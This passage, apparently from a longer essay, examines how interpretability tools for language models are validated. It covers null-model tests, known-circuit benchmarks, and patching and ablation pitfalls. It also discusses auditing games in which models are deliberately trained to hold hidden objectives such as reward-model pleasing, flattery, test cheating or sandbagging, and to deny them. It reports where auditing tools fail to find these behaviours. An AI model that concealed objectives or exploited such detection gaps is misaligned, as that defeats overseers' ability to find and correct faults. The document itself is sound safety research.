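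In a numerical simulation, a finer grid brings the program's result closer to the solution of a known equation, and mathematicians have proved this for many methods. A sparse autoencoder has no such equation, and its reconstruction error can fall to zero without any gain in understanding. For example, a dictionary with one feature for every activation vector in its training data could reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active feature. Training a dictionary of the same size from a different random start can also give different features.

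Enlarging a dictionary changes what its features stand for. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but their responses to altered features matched the original model's slightly less well. An engineer therefore can't expect more computing power to bring her closer to the right answer, as she can with a grid, and has to check again each time she enlarges the dictionary.

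### Can verification be kept separate?

Winsberg's doubt that verification and validation can be separated is strongest where scientists adjust the equations and the method of calculation together until the result looks right. For example, a climate model's equations might make a valley 2°C too warm while its coarse grid makes it 2°C too cold. The output would match the thermometers, although both parts are wrong. Improving the grid would make the match worse, and the scientists might be tempted to go back to the coarse one.

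Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, extend the argument to whole climate models. These models face what they call confirmation holism, which means that evidence bears on the model as a whole and not on its individual parts. As *Fixing High-ECS Models* summarises their view, the parts interact so much that scientists find it extremely hard or even impossible to trace an error to one of them. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2018) attributes this problem to standard practices such as tuning and kludging, which modellers can't entirely avoid and which wear away the boundaries between modules.

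Engineers reply that they do separate the two checks. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can verify a simulation with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the bottleneck. According to Jebeile's *Verification & Validation of Computer Simulations*, the nuclear industry treats verification and validation as distinct phases. In the valley example, an engineer would refine the grid first, then compare the results with thermometer readings and discover that the equations run 2°C too warm. If she changed the code during validation, she would have to verify it again. According to Jebeile and Ardourel (2019), in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, the philosopher Margaret Morrison also thinks Winsberg overstates how entangled the two checks are.

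The engineers' reply is convincing where the equations stay the same as the grid gets finer, as they do for many bridges and engines. It is weaker for climate models, which use simplified formulas for clouds and other things smaller than a grid cell. Modellers often adjust these formulas to suit the size of the cell, so refining the grid can also change the equations. Still, O'Loughlin (2023) argues in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* that climate scientists have succeeded in finding the sources of errors despite the complexity, and suggests that they keep a catalogue of likely errors to help with future cases.

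Researchers tune interpretability tools much as climate scientists tune their models. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for up to a few hundred active features per token because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs, and they chose the thresholds for removing minor nodes by hand. In their experiments, they often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change the output, and they typically reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. This is in one respect worse than tuning a climate model, because climate scientists adjust their models to fit measurements of the real climate, while a researcher who adjusts a tool until its graphs are readable may only be moving it towards what people find plausible.

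Li's experiments include a case where errors cancelled. The corrected estimate was far better than the original at predicting which features would change. But when Li put the predictions back into the model, the corrected ones were worse at predicting how the model's preference for the right verb form would shift. The features that entered or left the top 16 added up to a bigger change than the model itself made, and the original estimate avoided this error only because it ignored those features. Anyone who had tuned the tool to predict the verb preference would therefore have kept the original estimate, even though it was worse at predicting which features would change.

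Verification and validation are easier to separate in interpretability than in climate science, because a researcher can compare an approximation with an exact rerun before she interprets anything. Tuning is harder to control, but she can at least fix her choices early. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped their features before measuring the effects of altering them, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. Li fixed the autoencoders, the text positions and the criteria for success before testing any of the estimates, then reported the result on verbs even though it counted against the new method.

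## Testing the tool on networks whose answer is known

An interpretability tool can compute exactly what its definition says and still lead people to believe something false about the target model. Researchers can learn how often this happens by testing the tool on networks whose contents they already know, just as a chemist checks a balance with a standard 100-gram weight to learn how far to trust its other readings. Some of these networks have no mechanism to find, so anything the tool reports is a false positive. Others have a mechanism that somebody put there, so researchers can count how often the tool misses it.

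### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that calibration can't settle a dispute about something nobody has reliably detected before. His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. To decide whose detector was better, they had to know which result was right, but they could learn that only from a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

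Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. The detectors registered the pulses, and the critics' method of analysis picked out the pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real gravitational waves might have a different shape. Collins concluded from this exchange that all calibration assumes the test signal resembles the unknown one.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied in 1994 that the critics had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result. They had also analysed their own data with Weber's method, in case he was right about the shape, and still found nothing. Weber had once reported simultaneous signals at two detectors when, because of a time-zone error, he was comparing recordings made about four hours apart. No wave could have caused those matches, so his procedure was evidently finding signals in noise. Franklin's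 reply does not remove Collins's assumption, but it shows that people can often test doubts about resemblance.

Interpretability has a similar circularity. A good sparse autoencoder finds the features the target model uses, but the only lists of those features come from sparse autoencoders and similar tools. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily than Weber's critics could, because they can build networks whose features they already know.

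### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The scan divided the salmon's brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance the activity in a few seemed to follow the task.

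Testing a dictionary of features can produce false findings by chance. Suppose none of 10,000 features has anything to do with deception, and a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, which an unrelated feature passes one time in twenty. She should expect 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 false "deception features". The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each feature has to pass at the 0.0005% level. This keeps the chance of even one false hit to at most 5%, but she will miss real effects that are weak.

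*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The experimenters gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, and checked many directions in its activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several directions had a statistically significant correlation, though correcting for the number of tests would remove these. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. A random network still gives the word "awful" the same starting numbers every time, so its activations contain information about which words are in a sentence. The probe can learn to predict sentiment from that information even though the network is untrained.

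Chance is therefore the wrong standard for a probe. A better one is a null model, a network that lacks the mechanism in question. The paper's test trains the same probe on *B* randomised copies of the model and computes

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (*B* + 1)

If none of 100 copies does as well, *p* is 1/101, or about 1%. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 5%.

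In the trained BERT, probes for sentiment easily beat guessing at every layer, but this test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. The sentiment probes' accuracy was therefore no evidence that training had put the information there. BERT may still compute sentiment, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the randomised copies, but only in the middle layers.

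A third experiment looked for geographic information in Pythia-160M, a small open model. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude using only the embeddings, the numbers the model assigns to words before its first layer. It explained about 38% after random layers. The probe did better after trained layers than after random ones, clearly so by the end, but only slightly better than it did with the embeddings alone. Someone who saw only the final score could easily credit the layers with geographic information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

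### What each null model rules out

Beating a null model eliminates one rival explanation, and a researcher has to choose which.

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture and the input text | Any network of this design would give the same result |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The model's starting numbers for each word | The result comes from the embeddings alone |
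| One block of layers random | The rest of the trained model | What that block learned makes no difference |
| Partly trained copy | Whatever the model learned early | The effect was already there at that stage of training |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | The choice of individual neurons doesn't matter |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the mix of labels | The probe could have fitted any labels equally well |

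Passing one of these tests can mean very little. The classifier that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces passed the last test in the table, but its output did not show who had committed a crime.

Researchers used random weights this way before the current tools existed. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. Some methods gave very different maps, as they should. But guided backpropagation, a popular method, gave nearly the same maps even though the network could no longer recognise anything. Its maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, and people had found them convincing because objects have edges.

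### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this kind of test on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, along with several randomised versions of each. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as its input had activations, with 32 features active at a time. They took 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model label them, and scored how well the labels predicted where the features were active.

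In many settings, trained and random models scored similarly. The random models lagged most at the smallest size and less as the models grew. In a control experiment, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, and the scores dropped to about chance. The random networks' high scores therefore depended on each word having consistent starting numbers. For example, one feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-weight model responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or Asics shoes. An auditor could easily label such a feature but couldn't use it to find out what the model has learned.

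The average label score failed the test as evidence of learned computation, but Heap and colleagues don't conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They measured how many different words each feature responded to, and this variety increased in later layers of trained models but not of random ones. They also mention two earlier comparisons in which trained models did clearly better, one with single-layer language models and one with models that play chess.

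Later work found a measure that distinguishes a trained network from a random one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) retrained autoencoders from different random starts and counted how many features reappeared. A large share reappeared on the trained GPT-2, but few did on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though the features there could still get high label scores.

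Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the target model, choosing the dictionary's directions at random and letting training move them only a little. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and normal ones scored 0.72.

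But "a little" understates how far the directions could move. Each could turn by up to 37 degrees, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two unrelated directions are almost always close to a right angle. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and in one design the share of variation explained fell from 85% to 58%. Learning the directions therefore does make a difference, but an interpretability score of 0.90 is poor evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right ones.

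### Networks with a known circuit

A tool that never reported anything would pass every dead-salmon test. To measure misses, researchers need something that is definitely there.

The easiest way to get a known answer is to skip the network and generate artificial activations. Korznikov and colleagues picked 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems true of real models, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost all common ones. An auditor could therefore miss a feature for some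 dangerous but unusual behaviour, because it would be among the rare ones.

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports an even worse result. In a space of 64 dimensions with 500 features, 50 of which affected the output, autoencoders recovered none of the 50 in any of 24 runs, even when a match needed a cosine similarity of only 0.3. Calibration experiments need a null model for comparison. Here, a dictionary of 500 random directions would come that close to about 98% of the targets by chance, so a fault in the test seems as likely as a fault in the tool, unless the count left out most of the learned features.

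Researchers can also build a whole network whose circuit they already know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, such as a program that sorts a list or computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. The compiler assigns each step to particular heads and MLPs, so the correct circuit is known exactly. But compiled networks are unusually tidy, with a separate place in the residual stream for each variable and mostly zero weights, so a tool could do well on them and still fail on networks where concepts share neurons.

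InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), uses networks that are closer to ordinary models because they learn their weights by training. The training includes patching, and penalises the network if swapping a component's activation doesn't change the output as the intended circuit requires, or if a component outside the circuit affects the output at all. One network was trained to find the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, using a circuit that its makers specified.

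The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, also compares tools on larger models. In its tests of locating concepts, sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, and a method that learns from labelled examples did best. But the correct circuit is known only for the network that MIB takes from InterpBench. For models such as GPT-2 Small, MIB has to score a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and more than one circuit might do that.

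### Auditing games

An auditing game tests people who examine AI models. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and others who don't know the objective try to find it. A few physicists ran a similar test in September 2010 by secretly faking a signal in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. Their colleagues found the signal, analysed it for months and wrote a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake.

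In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an influential game in which four teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model's training data included invented documents about odd preferences of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to satisfy these preferences and not to admit it. Three teams discovered the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, while the losing team could only converse with it. The game showed that outsiders can find a hidden objective, but not how much interpretability contributed compared with searching the data.

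Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Two prompting tricks that had drawn hints of the objective from the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples almost never worked on the new model. The researchers then examined the 20 most active features of a ready-made sparse autoencoder and found one that was active when the model satisfied many of the different preferences. This is promising, but they knew what they were looking for. In the ordinary Llama model, this feature responds mostly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor who relied on its usual label could easily have missed it.

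Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to its success. Anthropic developed the agent on this game, so the success rates may overstate its ability.

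One model is a narrow basis for judging a tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it, and each was then trained in one of two ways not to confess it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the behaviour after each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

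The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals, by using another language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped with only one of the four kinds of model, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. One such tool, which steers the model towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3% because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

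The averages hide some successes. One planted behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. With one kind of model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With prompts from another language model, it succeeded in 15 of 16. In a different case, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator did not infer the cheating. A more capable investigator might have, so these figures reflect both the tool and its user.

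*Pando* (2026) points out another way to misjudge a tool. If people can discover a behaviour by asking good questions, a tool may seem to help only because it prompted better questions. *Pando* therefore compares each tool with an equal amount of ordinary questioning, and varies whether the model explains itself truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were true, questioning did at least as well as every tool that looked inside the model. Interpretability tools therefore need to be shown to help when the model's explanation is missing or false, and auditors can't tell in advance whether they are in that situation.

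### What a positive result means

Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden aim, and that a test detects 90% of those that do. If *f* is the share of harmless models that the test flags by mistake, the chance that a flagged model really has a hidden aim is

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × *f*)

If 50 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, a test that catches 90% of hidden aims flags 45 of them. If *f*, the share of harmless models it flags, is 20%, the test also flags 190 of the 950 harmless models, so only 45 of the 235 flagged models, or 19%, have a hidden aim. If *f* is 2%, it flags 19 harmless models, and 45 of the 64 flagged models, or 70%, have a hidden aim. An auditor who knows only that the test catches 90% of hidden aims can't tell which of these cases applies.

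Even if a tool raises no false alarms, a researcher needs to test it on about 150 clean models to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 2%. *AuditBench* has no clean models, since all 56 have a planted behaviour, and an investigator that always makes ten guesses would also make ten about a harmless model. Its results therefore show how often a tool helps to find a planted behaviour, but not how likely a positive finding is to be correct. A 2025 auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues included both harmless models and models that deliberately underperformed, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell them apart.

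How much an auditor learns from a clean result depends mostly on how often the test misses a hidden aim. If the test catches 90% of hidden aims and has a 2% false-positive rate, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden aim from 5% to about 0.5%. But on the hardest kind of model in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 22.2%. With that success rate and the same false-positive rate, a clean result would lower the chance only from 5% to about 4%.

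### Planted and natural mechanisms

All these rates come from mechanisms that researchers planted, so Weber's objection to the pulses comes up again. Researchers plant most of these behaviours by briefly training a finished model further on data that is almost entirely about the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) calls this training narrow and finds that the training method strongly affects how easy a planted model is to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals. A habit that a model picks up gradually from trillions of words might be spread much more widely through its internals and be harder to find.

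In their own results, the success rate depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. For the same 14 behaviours, it averaged 51.3% across tools with the easiest method and 22.2% with the hardest. Success also depends on which behaviour is planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions, and an AI auditor found bias by race more often than bias by gender, and bias by age least often. When the auditor had no interpretability tools, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. If success varies this much among planted behaviours, nobody can assume that the rate for natural ones is close to any of these rates.

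Planted behaviours may not even be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers train many of these models intensively not to confess, while a natural fault might not be concealed at all. Still, a tool that fails on every kind of planted behaviour gives auditors no reason to rely on it for natural ones. Finding planted behaviours is a necessary test, and success is stronger evidence if the planting methods were very different from one another. An auditor with enough access could also plant a behaviour in a copy of the model she is examining, much as the LIGO team faked a signal in the real detectors. She would then know how her tools perform on that model, though not how they perform on a fault that arose there naturally.

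*Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether success with planted behaviours transfers to natural ones. It uses a test that doesn't require planting, measuring how much a tool helps an AI agent predict a model's behaviour in counterfactual experiments. Researchers can find the right answer by changing the input and running the model again. This works for any model they can run, but the answer covers only what the model does, not the mechanism behind it.

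## Testing the finding by intervening on the model

Calibration measures how often a tool is right about networks whose contents people already know. An auditor also needs to know whether a particular finding about the target model is true. The most direct test is to change the part of the model that the finding describes and check whether the output changes as the finding predicts.

### Ablation, patching and interchange

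A researcher who ablates a component has to choose a value to replace its activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can give later layers inputs they never received in training. Suppose an activation always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers have learned to subtract 10 from it. If the researcher sets it to zero, the result is −10 instead of a number between −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in GPT-2 Small by using mean ablation, which replaced each head's activation with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes what varies, such as which name it is.

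The replacement value therefore affects what the test measures. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero ablation also tests the parts of the model that determine that a name is needed. Mean ablation leaves that information in place and tests only how the model picks the name.

In activation patching, the replacement comes from a run on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with an example about landmarks:

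1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in place of the component's own.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

An interchange intervention tests a proposed algorithm as well as a location. The researcher matches a variable in the algorithm to some of the model's activations, patches in those activations from another input, and works out what the algorithm would output if only that variable had changed. In the circuit for finding the right name, one variable is whether the repeated name came first or second. In "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name, John, came second, so the model avoids the second name and answers "Mary". If the researcher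 patches in the position signal from a sentence where the repeated name came first, the model should avoid the first name and wrongly answer "John". The share of patches that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy. Because the algorithm predicts a specific mistake, a high score is unlikely to arise by chance.

### How the name-finding circuit scored

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it. Let *F*(*M*) be the average lead of the right name over the wrong one in the full model, and *F*(*C*) the average lead when only the circuit is intact. Then

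faithfulness = *F*(*C*) / *F*(*M*)

Wang and colleagues measured a logit difference of about 3.10 in favour of the right name for the 26-head circuit, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%. These differences correspond to odds of about 22 to 1 and 35 to 1.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit is the right one. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup heads and the negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. By faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would have been the better account, even though they knew it was incomplete.

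They therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should respond alike to damage. For any set *K* of the circuit's heads, researchers can ablate *K* in both and compute

incompleteness = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

This difference should be small for every *K*, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. The 26-head circuit did well on random sets and on whole groups, such as all the name movers, but the 13-head circuit did not. When a search algorithm built up *K* head by head to make the difference as large as possible, it found sets where the difference for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire lead. The 13-head circuit did about as badly. The sets found by the search mixed heads from several groups, and nobody has explained why they matter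 so much.

The last test was minimality, which requires that every head in the circuit be useful. For each head, the researchers removed a chosen set of other heads, then checked whether removing that head as well noticeably changed the lead. Every head passed, but the smallest change was about 1% of the original lead, and the researchers could choose the most favourable set for each head.

All these scores are averages. A circuit that scores 0% on one sentence and 200% on another averages 100% without reproducing the model's behavior on either. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness varied widely between individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores become very large when the model's own lead on a sentence is close to zero. The average also depends on details of the ablation, and in one reasonable variant the median was well over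 100%.

### When two parts do the same job

Ablating components one at a time can miss parts that are essential. Suppose two units each output 1 if a name has occurred before, and a later unit outputs 1 if at least one of them does. On a sentence with a repeated name, the results are:

| Run | Unit A | Unit B | Later unit | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| A ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
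| B ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If either of two units can detect repetition in a text, a researcher who ablates them one at a time finds no effect and may conclude that neither matters, although the model needs one of them to detect the repetition. She could ablate pairs, but GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Patching in activations often takes less work than ablating them. A researcher can start with a sentence that has no repeated name, where both units output 0, and patch in either unit's activation from a sentence that has one. If the later unit outputs 1 whichever activation she patches in, either unit is enough. If the later unit needed both, ablating either one would change its output, but patching in either one alone would not.

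Real redundancy can be harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Most of the backup heads do little of this work until the name movers are gone, so the ablation changes how the model works. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Other researchers have found similar compensation in larger models and call it the hydra effect.

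### Activations that never occur

An intervention can also have a large effect because it puts the model in a state that never occurs in an ordinary run. Suppose two parts of a model always represent the same name as the repeated one. Patching only one of them can make them represent different names. Later layers weren't trained on such mismatches, so the output may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Checking that each patched activation is within its usual range doesn't rule this out, because the combination can be new even if each value is common.

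The risk is greater when researchers patch only part of an activation. If they think a concept corresponds to a direction, they can replace the component along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. One popular method, distributed alignment search, uses training to adjust the direction until patching along it changes the output in the desired way.

Makelov and colleagues built a tiny network that shows how intervening on a model can mislead people. It copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0. The units hold (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5.

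If a researcher patches the third unit from the run on 5 into the run on 1, the units hold (1, 0, 5) and the output is 5. This result is correct, since the third unit carries the number. She could instead patch along a direction that points equally towards the first and second units. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The units then hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch also works perfectly, but it takes information from a unit that the output does not depend on and uses it to activate a pathway that is dormant in every unpatched run.

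Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They looked at an MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers that Wang and colleagues had found made no significant contribution to the task. Patching in the whole layer's activations from a sentence with the names in the other order increased the right name's lead by 8%, but patching along a single trained direction reduced it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights discard, the reduction was only 13.5%, so most of the effect depended on that part.

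### The reply, and a better comparison

Several of the people who developed distributed alignment search disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied the same check to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right one. If a researcher removes the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, the remaining part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The check would therefore reject the correct unit. They also noted that the trained direction in GPT-2 Small made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of patches, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component that removes about half of the lead is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself, because several components usually contribute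 to the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right that the check isn't decisive, but their objection doesn't affect the comparison with the whole layer. If the layer normally supplied the name movers with information about which name to avoid, patching the whole layer should have reduced the right name's lead. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer might contain two signals that normally cancel out, with the trained direction changing only one of them. Even then, it would be wrong to say that the layer passes on the position of the repeated name.

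Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this comparison into a general rule. They prove that, to a first approximation,

effect of patching everything = effect of patching one part + effect of patching the rest

as long as the two parts are at right angles in activation space. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. Training that rewards a larger effect favours such parts. On CausalGym, a benchmark for this kind of method, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, so that it aimed for the effect the network itself produces instead of rewarding ever larger ones. Most of the excess disappeared.

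An auditor who reads that a trained direction has a large effect should therefore ask for the effect of patching the entire state at the same place. By this standard, the effect looks somewhat inflated even in Makelov and colleagues' example of a successful search. Patching a trained direction in the residual stream reduced the right name's lead by 140.7%, while patching the entire stream at that point reduced it by 123.6%.

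### Several explanations for one network

Even careful interventions may leave more than one explanation that fits the evidence, in which case the question is not identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. Underspecification means there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, a probe may detect repeated names or some other cue that accompanies them in every sentence the researcher collected. This mostly affects tools that only observe, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation, such as only simple probes. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behavior, like the two redundant units. This mostly affects interventions, and researchers can address it by intervening in more ways, for instance by ablating both units.

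In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and a single output, and had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 circuits still gave the right answers. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

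They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates and searching for neurons that matched the steps. The search found 159 matches with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including matches for both algorithms. So even a perfect score on a demanding test did not determine which algorithm the network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because fewer neurons were unused. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to recognise handwritten 0s and 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

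These counts make the disagreement look worse than it is, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different sets of neurons. The network has only six hidden neurons, so many of the 85 circuits must overlap heavily. A language model is also very different from a network that computes XOR. Still, as Méloux and colleagues say, anyone who thinks the problem goes away in larger models should show why.

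All 85 circuits give the right answer for every combination of inputs, so someone who only wants to predict the undamaged network can use any of them. But removing a behaviour by editing the network requires knowing where that behaviour is. With a language model, even prediction is less reliable, because nobody can test every input and two explanations that have agreed so far may disagree on the next one.

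### Confirmed but never verified

Earth scientists had a similar debate about simulations. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant establish that the model is true, not just check that a program solves its equations. They also objected to calling a model "validated" to mean that it shows how the real system works. In their view, observations can only confirm a model, to varying degrees. Their examples included models that US agencies used to assess Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a nuclear waste site.

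Part of the argument is pure logic. If someone promises to stay home when it rains, finding her at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, if a proposed circuit predicts that ablating certain heads will hurt the model's performance, seeing performance drop doesn't prove the circuit is right, because a different circuit may predict the same drop. Oreskes and colleagues also give three reasons that concern natural systems, some of which apply to neural networks much more than others.

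Natural systems are open. A hydrologist never knows the properties of all the rock between boreholes, so she has to fill in the gaps with assumptions. If a prediction fails, she may be unable to tell whether her theory or one of the assumptions was wrong. A forward pass is about as closed as anything outside mathematics, because the weights, code and input determine every activation. A researcher who claims that ablating three heads reduces the correct name's lead on 500 listed sentences can settle the matter by running all 500. The system becomes open again if the claim covers future use, because people will type things that no researcher thought of. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions scientists later compared with what had happened. None of the predictions was accurate, and such failures usually came from a wrong picture of the system or a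 later change in conditions.

Scientists also have incomplete access to natural systems. Oreskes and colleagues point out that fully measuring an underground rock formation would require so many drill holes that they might change how water flows through it. Patching can also create conditions that would not otherwise exist, but a researcher can undo a patch and start again. Anyone with the weights has complete access to the network, but nobody can try every input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

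The remaining reason, that different models can produce the same results, applies fully to neural networks, as the XOR experiment shows. Oreskes and colleagues say their conclusion no doubt holds for many artificial intelligence models too. They are right about claims that describe how a network works in general, but their conclusion is too pessimistic for narrow claims about what happens on a fixed list of inputs, which researchers can check.

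### Predictions about new inputs

According to Oreskes and colleagues, confirming observations support a model more when they are numerous and varied. For an interpretability finding, the most useful tests are usually predictions, especially surprising ones, about inputs that were not used to produce the finding.

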